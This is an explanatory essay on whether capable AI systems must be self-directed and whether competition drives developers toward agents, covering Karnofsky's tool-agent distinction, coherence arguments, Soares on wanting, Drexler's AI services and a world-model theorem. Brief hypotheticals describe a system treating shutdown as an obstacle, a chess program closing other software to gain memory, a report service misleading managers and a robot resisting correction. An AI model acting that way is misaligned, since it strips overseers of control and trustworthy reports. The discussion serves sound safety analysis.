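# Must a capable AI system be self-directed, and does competition push developers to build one that is?

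## What is a self-directed AI system?

A self-directed AI system is a computer program that works toward an objective over many steps, choosing its own subgoals and actions and carrying them out without a person approving each one. Most software does not work this way. A spreadsheet recalculates when someone types in a number, and a simple chatbot answers a question and waits for the next. In the mid-2020s, AI companies began using language models (programs that learn from huge bodies of text to produce more of it) for longer jobs, such as fixing software bugs or operating a computer through its windows and buttons. OpenAI's Operator and Cognition's Devin were early products of this kind, which the companies call "agents".

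Well before anyone could build a useful self-directed AI system, researchers disagreed about whether a sufficiently capable system must be self-directed, and whether competition would push developers to build self-directed systems even if other kinds could do the work. The answers matter because a self-directed system acts without a person who approves each step and can stop a mistake before it does harm.

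*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys the research and finds that "AI agent" still has no widely accepted definition. Two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, emphasize different properties, and a system can have either one without the other. OpenAI describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which means working without help. Anthropic describes language models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", which means choosing their own steps.

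### Approval, subgoals and final goals

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines a system's autonomy as how far its developers designed it to operate without its user's involvement. One of its examples is a program whose only tool is a calculator, but which runs in the background all day and works through large volumes of sums unsupervised. This program acts without approval, so it is highly autonomous by this definition, but it chooses almost nothing. The paper contrasts it with a system that has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback. Such a system might draw up an entire plan and still take only steps that someone had approved.

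Drawing up the plan means choosing subgoals, the things a system seeks because they help it reach something else. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate this on a scale they call goal complexity. A system at the bottom pursues one simple goal directly, while a system higher up breaks a complex goal into many subgoals and balances them against each other. They rate autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from a system that can act only as its principal (the person or people it works for) dictates to one that performs every task without oversight.

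They reserve the top of the goal scale for systems that also generate their own goals. This differs from finding subgoals, because a system that is very good at finding subgoals may have no final goal, one it seeks for its own sake, beyond the one its user typed in.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how this difference affects people's judgments of who caused a harm. They gave each of roughly 160 British and American participants one of three stories about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. In the first, the user orders the hacking. In the second, the user asks only for money, and the system chooses hacking as the method. In the third, the system sets out to gain influence, works out that money would help, and hacks the banks. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how far the system and the user had each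 caused the losses. When the user chose the method, the system scored 62 and the user 82. When the system chose the method, it scored about 80 and the user 51. When the system also chose the goal, it scored 78, which was not significantly different from its score when it chose only the method.

These intuitions about blame in invented stories don't show how AI systems work, but they may help explain why the argument gets muddled. People treat a machine that picks its own method much as they would treat one with its own purpose. The word "autonomy" adds to the confusion. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) starts from the word's meaning in philosophy, the ability to decide one's own goal of action, and infers that autonomy in AI involves the absence of direct, real-time human intervention. But the calculator program runs without intervention even though it doesn't decide its own goal.

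A system is self-directed in means if it chooses how to reach a goal that someone else set, and self-directed in ends if it has final goals that nobody set. The commercial case for self-direction is almost entirely about means, because customers will pay for a system that works out how to reach their goals, but it is hard to see who would pay for one that has its own. Whether a system can become very good at choosing means without acquiring final goals of its own is contested.

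### Agents and goals

"Agent" and "goal-directed" also differ in meaning. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook defines an agent very broadly, as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. A toy robot whose only rule is to reverse whenever its bumper touches something is an agent by this definition, but it is hardly goal-directed. A goal-directed system behaves so as to bring about some outcome and changes course when circumstances change, whereas the robot will keep bouncing between two walls until its battery runs down. A route planner that finds another road when the first one jams is a little goal-directed, even though it doesn't drive the car.

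Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, treats goal-directed agency as a bundle of abilities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. A system with all of them understands that it is part of the world and affects it. It considers many plans, including long ones, and chooses between them by the value of their outcomes, taking account of effects that are far away or a long time off. It pursues the plan it judges best without internal conflict, and revises that plan when things change. A calculator probably has none of these abilities. A satellite navigator that reroutes around congestion has some ability to choose by outcome, but little of the rest. People have a good deal of all of them, but they also keep to rules whatever the outcome and are often in conflict with themselves.

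I would not want to lean on the exact list, and Ngo does not claim that it is complete.

It is useful because it shows how many ways a system can fall short of being self-directed. A system might plan very well but ignore everything that happens after next week. Another might answer hard questions using a detailed picture of the world that leaves itself out. LawZero, a research organisation pursuing an approach devised by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides agency into three broader parts: affordances (what a system is able to do to the world), goal-directedness and intelligence. It too treats each as a matter of degree, and it hopes to raise intelligence while keeping the other two low.

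### Karnofsky's two procedures

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that warned of danger from advanced AI. In an exchange with the programmer Jaan Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), he suggested that if a computer could calculate what the world would look like after various actions, its designers could have it report the results and do nothing else. He compared this to Google Maps, which scores possible routes to the user's destination by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can ask for another.

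Karnofsky wrote the idea out as a short program. It turns the user's request into a scoring rule *U*, runs through every available action *a*, predicts the outcome *f*(*a*, *D*) of each from a fixed body of data *D*, and selects the action with the highest *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*)). The last line reports that action. He thought only the prediction function *f* needed to do anything that the people and computers of the time could not.

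His 2012 critique of the institute, which a forum post reproduces as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, boils this down to two procedures:

- A tool computes the best action, by some measure and from the data it has. Then it displays that action, along with its likely effects and the other actions that scored well.
- An agent computes the best action in just the same way. Then it executes it.

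Karnofsky's central claim is that wherever the computing is a distinct part of a program, programmers can follow it with an instruction to display the result instead of an instruction to execute it. He believed that nearly all the software of 2012 allowed this. IBM's Watson, which had played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as well have listed its top candidate answers with their scores. He also had an intuition that intelligence always involves scoring the options before acting on any of them, though he was "not highly confident" of it. A tool that needed more data would include collecting it among its suggestions, and people would decide whether to do so.

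The swap also works in the other direction. Tallinn asked whether it would be trivial to add a main loop that kept consulting the predictor and acting on the results, and Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely." Displaying plans can also be difficult. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in *Tools versus agents* that the best plan for a complicated aim may be a long string of emails, payments and typed commands, so the people choosing between plans would depend on the program's summaries. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, classed the tool as a type of oracle that makes plans. An oracle is a system that only outputs answers to questions.

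### Where the last step sits now

Karnofsky later became less sure of all this. He had guessed that the tool-agent distinction explained why experts seemed unworried about advanced AI, but he withdrew the guess in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, also gives reinforcement learning as a technical reason for doubt.

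In reinforcement learning, a program tries something and receives a score for how well it went, and the training procedure adjusts the program to make high-scoring actions more likely. Karnofsky came to think that this might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. It also seemed to make it very hard for programmers to see how the program reaches its choices. He still gave the tool approach some chance. But a program trained this way may go straight from a situation to an action, without producing a list of scored options that could be displayed.

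Systems built on language models still have something like Karnofsky's last step, but it now happens outside the model. A language model by itself produces text. The scaffold, ordinary program code around the model, turns that text into action by calling the model repeatedly, giving it tools and passing on its outputs. If the model's text contains a command to send an email, the scaffold can send the email and return the result to the model for its next turn. Without that code, the command is only text on a screen. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore warn that the same model can have a very different profile depending on its scaffold and surroundings. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also counts this code, along with the permissions a system holds, among the mechanisms that constitute the system's autonomy.

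The scaffold is also the natural place to add a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve a step before the system continues. For example, the scaffold can pause before certain commands. Feng and colleagues describe how one model, given the same tools and research request, could work at several levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the user plans the work and the system suggests search terms. At a higher level, the system plans and does the work, checking with the user as it goes. These scenarios are hypothetical, not product tests, but they make it plausible that developers can choose a level of autonomy without changing the model.

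A tool with little self-direction, such as Google Maps, displays each step and leaves a person to carry it out. This drawback is easy to miss with Google Maps because a route takes one calculation, with perhaps a few corrections on the way. It matters more in the many jobs that take thousands of steps, each of which depends on how the last one turned out.

### Halving a battery's failure rate

Suppose a manufacturer asks an AI system to halve a battery's failure rate. This is a high-level goal because it specifies an outcome but not the steps to reach it.

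A tool would take the test records and return a ranked list of changes, perhaps a thicker separator or a lower charging limit, with the expected effect of each. The engineers would pick one, build the cells, test them and give the tool the new data.

A set of AI services would split the work. An AI service performs one bounded task and then stops. One might sort the failures by cause, another might propose new electrolytes, and a third might simulate ageing. The engineers would decide which service to run next and what to do with its output. Eric Drexler has proposed that advanced AI as a whole could take this form.

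A predictor gives the probability that a statement is true, and its training takes no account of the effects its answers have. LawZero's planned "Scientist AI" is meant to be a predictor. The engineers might ask how likely it is that a lower charging limit would halve the failure rate within a year, and get an answer such as 30 per cent. If they wanted a better proposal, they would have to come up with it themselves and then ask about it.

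A self-directed system would start by working out what it needed to know. It might pull the warranty records, notice that most failures follow fast charging in cold weather, and book laboratory time to take some failed cells apart. If the cells showed a manufacturing fault instead, it would drop the charging theory, trace the fault to one machine, change that machine's settings and check the next batches. It would do this without anyone approving each step. The manufacturer would still set the goal, so the system would be self-directed in means only. A system with a human in the loop might investigate in the same way but wait for approval before changing the machine's settings.

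### The necessity claim and the competition claim

The necessity claim is that a sufficiently capable system must be self-directed. In the battery example, this could mean that no tool, predictor or set of services would ever be good enough for engineers to halve the failure rate, however skilled they were. It could also mean that anything good enough would choose and pursue subgoals, whether or not its makers intended it to.

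The competition claim is that self-directed systems outperform others, and that this pushes rival developers to build them. The first part could be true and the second false, for instance if a self-directed system worked faster but made mistakes whose harm outweighed the time saved.

The competition claim can be true even if the necessity claim is false. Suppose one company's engineers use a tool to halve a failure rate in a year, while a rival's self-directed system does it in three months. The tool succeeded, so self-direction was not necessary, but the first company finished nine months later and so has a reason to switch to a self-directed system. The competition claim matters only if the necessity claim is false, because if only a self-directed system could do the job, there would be no other kind of system for it to outperform.

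In 2011, Tallinn argued to Karnofsky that groups with rival systems like Google Maps would be under "enormous strategic pressure" to make theirs the most powerful, in part by cutting the time it spent waiting for the next human interaction. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure but thought it mattered little, since the first reckless group to switch its system on would probably win anyway. In 2012, he responded to the argument that people would build agents to outrun other teams. He said that a programmer who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and that the proper remedy was security measures to stop such people. He was defending the possibility of tools, and did not refute the claim that competition pushes developers to build agents. Gwern Branwen later made a fuller case for that claim in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

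Karnofsky's own example now supports the same conclusion. He wrote to Tallinn that connecting a car to Google Maps so that the program did the driving was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Drivers still get across cities well with a map on a screen, but companies found having the program drive tempting enough to spend years on it. Waymo's driverless car was one of four existing systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel chose to profile in 2025.

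## Does being very capable make a system pursue goals?

The most mathematical defence of the necessity claim comes from the theory of rational choice.

### Choices that nobody can exploit

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern studied choices between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. They assumed that the chooser's preferences meet four conditions:

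- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the chooser prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the chooser prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the chooser prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A.

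They proved that for any such chooser there is a utility function *u*, which gives each outcome a number, such that the chooser always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. A coin toss between outcomes with utilities 10 and 0 has an expected utility of 5, so the chooser would take it over a guaranteed outcome with utility 4.

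A chooser who breaks these conditions may be easy to exploit. Suppose a trader prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a cent for the swap. Starting with an apple, she pays a cent for a cherry, another for a banana, and a third to get an apple back. She has lost three cents and still has only an apple, and her preferences would lead her to make the same trades again.

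The coherence argument applies this to machines. A system much cleverer than people would presumably notice a leak like the trader's and close it, so people shouldn't expect to find one. According to the argument, if nobody can exploit the system's choices, those choices must meet the four conditions, so the system acts as if it maximises expected utility. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes how people concluded from this that advanced AI will tend to be goal-directed. Many readers took the argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, but some of them now think he meant only that a system which already has goals will pursue them as if maximising expected utility.

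### A robot that only twitches

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that a system can behave in any way and still maximise some utility function. For any system, let *U*(*h*, *a*) be 1 if *a* is the action the system would take after history *h* (everything it has observed and done so far), and 0 otherwise. The system perfectly maximises *U*, because it scores 1 at every step and a system that behaved differently would score less.

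Even the behavior of a robot that only twitches maximizes some utility function. As Ronny Fernandez explains in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, the robot isn't trying to twitch as much as possible. A machine that was trying to do that might protect its power supply. This robot will let its battery run out, and some utility function gives the highest score to the battery running out exactly when it does.

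The fruit trader can count as coherent in the same way, because she may like histories in which she trades in circles. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts the general point that any behaviour is consistent with coherence.

Shah also offered an intuitive argument. If a very capable AI system would be dangerous, it should be just as dangerous in a world without chance, where it could predict everything perfectly. In that world the conditions about gambles hardly apply, which leaves roughly transitivity, meaning that a system that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It would be strange if that alone were enough to show that a machine will reshape the world to suit its purposes.

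The obvious repair is to allow only utility functions that depend on the state of the world and not on how it came about. The trader then clearly loses, since she ends up with the same apple and less money. Shah answers that this assumption needs its own justification, because the theorem doesn't require a system to care about states of the world. He thinks such justifications exist. For example, people may build goal-directed systems because they want goals achieved. But that is a prediction about people, which a theorem about choice can't establish.

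### Preferences with gaps

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, attacks the argument at an earlier step. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he finds that the theorem the argument's defenders keep citing doesn't exist. It would show that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow a strategy that some other available strategy beats. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived a utility function from their four conditions, but they didn't prove that breaking a condition leaves an agent worse off.

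The trader's lost cents are a good enough argument for transitivity, but completeness is harder to defend. Someone might prefer a week in Rome with a €10 voucher to the same week without it, but have no preference between either of these and a week in Oslo. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give Oslo the same number as both Rome trips while giving the trip with the voucher a higher number than the one without.

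A swindler might try to exploit the gap in her preferences. He offers to swap her Rome holiday and voucher for the Oslo holiday, and then Oslo for Rome without the voucher, which would leave her worse off. But she can protect herself by never accepting an option that is worse than something she has already turned down. She might take Oslo, but she'll refuse the second swap, so she avoids the loss without filling the gap.

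A defender of the coherence argument can point out that the rule makes her later choices depend on her earlier ones, so after many offers she may look much like someone who ranks everything. Whether she does depends on which offers she gets. This is far from a proof that any capable system must have a utility function, let alone a goal.

### Coherence as a pressure

Grace gives the best answer to both critics. She argues that coherence pushes systems towards goal-directed behaviour, even if it doesn't logically require it. AI Impacts adds that processes which make a system more coherent rarely produce anything like the twitching robot. If the trader notices her losses, she will probably settle on an order of preference for her fruit, and is very unlikely to decide instead that she loves circular trading. This argument doesn't need Thornley's missing theorem, provided that many inconsistencies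 lead to losses and something tends to correct them.

Yudkowsky has made a similar reply to Shah, but his is based on training. He argues that nearly any reinforcement learning that scores later outcomes will penalize a program for running in circles, so in practice training removes the odd preferences that Shah's construction needs. This expectation is reasonable, but it applies to one kind of training, and a developer might reach high capability with another.

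The pressure also depends on whether the system cares about what it loses. In the online debate over Shah's argument, one participant imagined a school class playing with a pretend stock market. The pupils don't care how much fake money they end up with and only want the share prices to show numbers they find funny. Anyone could easily profit from them, but they wouldn't lose anything they cared about. Another participant answered that such pupils would soon run out of money, leaving the market to players who did care about the money.

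Both seem right. The pupils could be very clever and still have no reason to become coherent about money. Profit-seekers take over this market because it rewards them. That is selection by competition, and it has little to do with how clever anyone is. To that extent, the defence of the coherence argument has become an early version of the claim about competition.

Two other proposals try to give coherence more content. Fernandez suggests asking whether it is useful to model a system as a utility maximiser, since a system for which the model is useful will also seem goal-directed. The model is useless for the twitching robot, because writing down the robot's utility function requires already knowing every twitch. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* quantifies a related idea by comparing two explanations of how a system's policy (its rule for choosing actions) arose. In the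 first, someone picked a reward function at random and then took a policy that is best for it. In the second, someone picked the policy itself at random. The more plausible the first explanation is relative to the second, the more coherent the policy. Under both proposals, goal-directedness is a matter of degree and has to be found by observation, so neither lets anyone infer it from capability.

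The claim that survives is that if a system already cares about outcomes, getting better at pursuing them will tend to make it look like a maximiser of expected utility. Whether a capable system cares about outcomes in the first place is a separate question.

### Long jobs and stubbornness

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) argues that the ability to finish long, difficult projects goes with wanting things, in a purely behavioural sense. A system wants an outcome in this sense if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people would start to talk about its goals, whatever was going on inside it.

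A chess program already wants checkmate in this sense, because it reaches it however its opponent plays. Large real-world projects bring many more surprises than a chess game, and a system that switched targets at every surprise would seldom finish one. Soares therefore expects systems that become good at such projects to return to their target after each setback. When he wrote, language models were poor at long projects and didn't seem to want much, and he regarded these as more or less the same fact.

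The chess program also shows how narrow such a goal can be. Programs that play far better than any person are not known to have shut down other software to free memory for their calculations. One participant in the debate over coherence described how a program that learns from its own games might come to do this. Suppose that searching very widely uses up the machine's memory, and the operating system responds by closing other programs. The chess program then has more room to search and wins more often, so training strengthens this kind of search. This could happen even if the chess program had no information about the other programs. The example is hypothetical, but it suggests that a narrow goal stays narrow only as long as the system has no way to benefit from anything outside its task.

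Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that the target a system ends up pursuing may not be the one its developers trained it for. Evolution favoured early humans who left more descendants, but humans came to want good meals, warm nights and the admiration of friends, and eventually invented birth control. A system that was good at removing obstacles in general and had a target of its own might treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle. If Soares is right, such a system would be self-directed in its ends as well as its means. But his claim is about how training produces goals, and the link between long projects and stubbornness does not support it.

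The link between being very capable and pursuing goals is hard to deny, but the AI system doesn't have to be what pursues them. Soares calls the link almost tautological because, by his definition, a system wants a target if it reliably reaches it despite all sorts of trouble. When engineers use a tool to halve a battery's failure rate, the persistence comes from the engineers, who abandon a theory that fails its test and return to the original problem. In Soares's sense, they and their tool together want a lower failure rate. Shah has similarly argued that, since people have goals and use AI to reach them, the combination of people and AI has to be goal-directed. He adds that nobody yet knows how to build a superintelligent system that stays free of goals while the combination has them.

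One of Shah's critics doubts that people can do their part in this. The critic argues that people who don't understand the system's plan will follow it blindly and become an extension of the machine, while people who do understand it might as well let the machine carry it out. But people can often check a plan they could never have devised, just as they can check the answer to a puzzle they couldn't solve. And a long project seldom keeps to its first plan, so letting the machine carry it out also means handing over later changes that nobody has seen yet. The critic is still right about projects whose plans change faster than people can read them, and for those projects Soares's argument does support the necessity claim.

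### Is it the model or the scaffold?

Even with no person involved, the persistence may come from outside the model. In reply to Soares, one reader predicted that most real-world agency would come from the scaffold, such as a loop that makes a language model plan, criticise its plan, carry it out, summarise the result and start again. Such a loop can keep the target in a file and include it in every call to the model, which then only has to choose the next step given the target and the current situation.

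This objection works better against some of the fears around Soares's argument than against the argument itself. A calculator inside a program that trades shares by itself is still a tool, but the program isn't. Similarly, the scaffold and the model together keep going until the job is done, and they form a self-directed system if nobody approves their steps. Where the persistence is located matters for control, because a user can edit a target that exists only as a line in a file, but editing the file won't remove the target if the model has one of its own.

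The reader who blamed the scaffold also forecast a 70 per cent chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that blinded judges preferred at least half the time to a novel picked at random from an American bookshop. He was 85 per cent confident that, if this happened, systems about as tool-like as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, could do it. But he had no test for "tool-like", and another participant replied that almost all of the disagreement was about finding one.

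An experimenter could test whether the loop supplies the persistence by removing it, stating the goal once at the start of a long session, and seeing whether the model still returns to the goal after several failures. If it does, the persistence didn't come from the loop, but the model might just be good at following an instruction it can still see. Stronger evidence would be an aim that nobody had supplied but that kept appearing in unrelated tasks, under scaffolds whose text never mentioned it. The most likely source of that aim would be the model.

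It is also hard to tell whether a system fails to reach a goal because it can't or because it doesn't make the effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities towards the goal it has been given. They test these abilities separately, on subtasks, and use the results to judge how well the model should do on the whole task. Suppose a model can read a battery test report accurately but, when asked to find the main cause of failure in fifty reports, reads three and guesses. Its subtask score shows that it could have done better, so the shortfall counts against its goal-directedness.

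Everitt and colleagues found that goal-directedness was distinct from task performance, and that most of the models they tested, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not fully goal-directed. So a model can have an ability without fully using it, which is some evidence against the idea that a capable system will also want things. Soares could fairly reply that he was only talking about systems that succeed at long jobs, and that a model that gives up after three reports isn't one of them. The method also measures only effort towards a goal the experimenters chose, so it would miss a model that was working hard towards a different one.

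### Instructions that leave out the steps

A simpler argument for self-direction is that users can't say in advance how to do everything they want done. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper from the University of Michigan, use the example of a driverless taxi. It would be useless if passengers had to specify every action needed to reach their destination, and it must sometimes swerve or brake before it could consult a human controller. Similarly, a system asked to buy a cinema ticket may have to check the listings, read reviews and recall what sort of film the person likes, though the request mentioned none of this.

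This is a strong argument for self-direction in means. The system has to find the steps that a high-level goal leaves open, since a user who could list them all would hardly need a capable system. But a user who can't specify the steps beforehand may still be able to approve them as they come up. The ticket buyer can check the film, the seat and the price before the system pays, while the taxi's passenger has no time to approve an emergency stop. The argument therefore establishes a need for full self-direction only in tasks that leave no time for approval.

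It gives no reason to think a capable system must choose its own ends. Chai and Railton themselves note that, for now, people mostly set the goals of AI systems, and the systems are free only to form subgoals and carry out plans. A self-driving taxi, for example, would be less useful if it changed the destination its passenger chose.

They do point out that agents in nature, including people, revise their final goals as well as their plans, and they connect this with flexibility, since an agent with more wired-in responses is less able to adapt to new circumstances. This could support a case for self-direction in final goals, but an AI system, unlike an animal, has users who can change their minds and tell it so. Their discussion of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, also counts against such a case. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and became stronger as its developers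 removed human guidance about how to play, but its goal was always to win the game, which the developers had fixed.

Means and ends are harder to tell apart when an instruction is vague. Chai and Railton imagine a household robot whose job is to keep the kitchen stocked. The robot has to learn what the family eats and choose which old food to put aside, so it partly decides what "stocked" means. It may get this wrong, and to an observer the mistake could look like the robot's own preference. But a correction from the family should fix the mistake, and if the robot resisted, that would be the first sign of something more than a misunderstanding.

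### What a competent agent has to know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, a description that predicts how its surroundings respond to its actions. The theorem is relevant to part of the argument that capable systems must be self-directed, but it does not prove the converse, that any system with a world model must pursue goals.

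Their setting is quite abstract. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other, and the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state never changes. The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, *n*. The agent needn't be perfect, but for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. Someone who can only watch how the agent responds to different goals can then estimate each *P* with an error of at most

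√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

If *P* is 0.7, *δ* is 0.1 and *n* is 101, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the true value. Deeper goals and better performance both reduce the error.

The proof works by making the agent place bets. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens 70 per cent of the time, and an observer wants to learn that figure from the robot's behaviour. The observer gives the robot the goal of pushing the door 100 times and lets it choose between two ways to succeed. If it moves left first, it succeeds when the door opens at most *k* times. If it moves right first, it succeeds when the door opens more than *k* times. A competent robot will go right when *k* is 40 and left when *k* is 90. By trying every value of *k*, the observer can find where the robot switches sides, which will be at about 70. The robot couldn't choose well without having the probability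 in some form, even if it never outputs the number.

Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the procedure on agents they trained in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. All of these agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The procedure still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

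The result depends on goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal for goals that it must achieve immediately after its first action and still reveal nothing about the probabilities. The original theorem also covered only agents that see the whole state of their environment and never act at random. Cifuentes removed both restrictions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026). An agent that acts at random must still learn about its environment, though an observer gets a less accurate model from it, and the proof requires *δ* to be below one half. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

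This is more informative than the utility function in Shah's construction. Richens and colleagues point out that one can assign beliefs and a utility function even to a policy that acts at random, but doing so reveals nothing about what the policy has learned. Their procedure recovers facts about the real environment, and a twitching robot would fail the competence test at the start.

But the theorem shows that competently pursuing goals requires knowledge of the world. To support the necessity claim, one would have to show the converse, that knowledge, or capability more broadly, entails pursuing goals. Richens and colleagues describe planning as a procedure that takes a world model and a goal and produces a policy, so a world model alone is not enough for planning. They describe passive oracles, which some researchers propose to build instead of agents, as "essentially world models". They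 also caution that they proved only that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

The agents in the theorem have no final goals of their own, either. Each takes whatever goal someone gives it and switches to another when asked, so at most it chooses its own means. Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract the world model from a capable agent and use it to check whether plans are safe. Someone could also build an agent by adding a goal and a planning procedure to an accurate world model, much like Tallinn's predictor with a main loop.

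## Can a set of separate AI services meet high-level goals?

If engineers can supply the persistence that a long project needs, they may not need an AI system that could carry out the whole project alone. Eric Drexler developed this idea at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. His technical report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a collection of AI services that can together do any task, though no single service can do every task.

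Drexler argues that there would be little practical reason to build the kind of AI agent that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, though he accepts that such an agent is possible. Bostrom described an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system with abilities as broad as a person's, that improves itself until it far surpasses people and then pursues its goal with enormous power.

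### A service that makes services

Drexler observes that people already divide AI development into fairly separate tasks, such as devising training methods, writing benchmark tests and searching for better network designs. He argues that if AI can gradually take over human tasks in general, it can gradually take over these too. By 2017, programs were already searching for better neural networks within limits that people had set. Better tools make it easier to develop still better ones, so AI could improve faster and faster without any program rewriting itself.

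Drexler then treats each of these tasks as a service that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Some services develop new ones by interpreting a request, suggesting how to meet it, building and testing a system, and monitoring it in use. In section 3, he equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. A set of services that can add whatever it lacks has this ability, so by his definition the set as a whole is generally intelligent. For example, if the battery manufacturer had no service for predicting how cells behave in the cold, the development services could train one on old test records.

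The development services can also build agents on request. Section 16 uses self-driving cars as its example. A central team pools the experience of many cars, uses it to train a better driving program, and tests the program before sending it to the whole fleet. A car that learned only from its own trips couldn't compete. So even when the product is an agent, it doesn't have to develop its own abilities.

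Drexler's claim is therefore narrower than the title of Section 12, "AGI agents offer no compelling value", makes it sound. The agents he means modify themselves and tend to pursue open-ended goals in the world. He does not object to a driverless taxi, which is self-directed in its means for the length of a trip.

His favourite example of a service is translation. A translation service might draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry and still do nothing but translate. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander compares this with physical machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, whereas engineers made the car, the crane and the gun separately. He suggests that evolution likewise packed many mental skills into one mind, along with goals and drives, and that engineers needn't copy this.

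### Dividing up the battery request

Translation is an easy case because the job ends once the text is produced, but halving a battery's failure rate is harder. Section 26 describes how services could handle such a design project. One service discusses the client's wishes in ordinary language, and another turns them into a formal specification. The core services propose designs, simulate them and score them against the specification, drawing on a library of earlier work. Designs that pass screening go into use, and the results inform the next round of designs.

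With a step added for laboratory tests, the battery project might divide like this:

| Service | What counts as doing it well | Who holds the goal of halving failures |
|---|---|---|
| Write the specification | A measurable target, with limits on cost and capacity | The engineers, who correct and accept it |
| Propose designs | Varied candidates that fit the specification | The engineers; the service has only their written specification |
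| Simulate | Accurate predictions of how each design ages | The engineers; the service needs no information about the goal |
| Plan tests | Informative tests within the laboratory's budget | The engineers, who approve the plan |
| Evaluate results | An accurate comparison of measured and predicted failures | The engineers, who decide whether to try again |
| Report | A clear account of the options and their risks | The managers, who choose a design |

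The simulator would work just as well on a design that failed twice as often. If the new cells did well in the laboratory but failed in hot countries, the evaluation service would record the mismatch and stop. Someone would then have to work out whether the simulator was wrong or the tests were too mild, and send the project back to the right step.

A specification can also leave out something that everybody takes for granted. A design might halve the failure rate by making the battery so heavy that no one would buy it. Drexler proposes a separate model that predicts what people would approve or disapprove of. The other services can use its predictions to drop such designs early.

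The reporting service needs particular care because a badly chosen score could reward it for swaying the managers' decision. Suppose a design would prevent 50 failures per thousand batteries, and an honest report gives it a 40 per cent chance of adoption. If the service is scored on the expected number of failures prevented, the honest report scores 0.4 × 50 = 20. A misleading report that raises the chance of adoption to 80 per cent scores 40. In section 25, Drexler proposes scoring advice by the result that following it would produce. Both reports then score 50, so misleading the managers would not raise the service's score. But he warns that developers who compete for customers may still end up selling the most appealing advice.

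Drexler applies the same approach to a much larger request in section 28. Nate Soares had warned that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that medical research consists of very different jobs, and he finds it hard to imagine developers training one generic system to do them all. Human oversight of experiments and clinical use is already part of the work, often by law. This is a good answer for medicine, where regulators would insist on dividing the work, but a battery manufacturer would have more freedom to give the whole project to one system if that worked better.

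### The case against one big agent

Drexler doubts that an AGI agent would work better than separate services. In section 12, he argues that customers want specific services, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and that no single service needs every ability AI could have. Military and economic competition rewards whoever delivers such results, so competition alone doesn't require an AGI agent.

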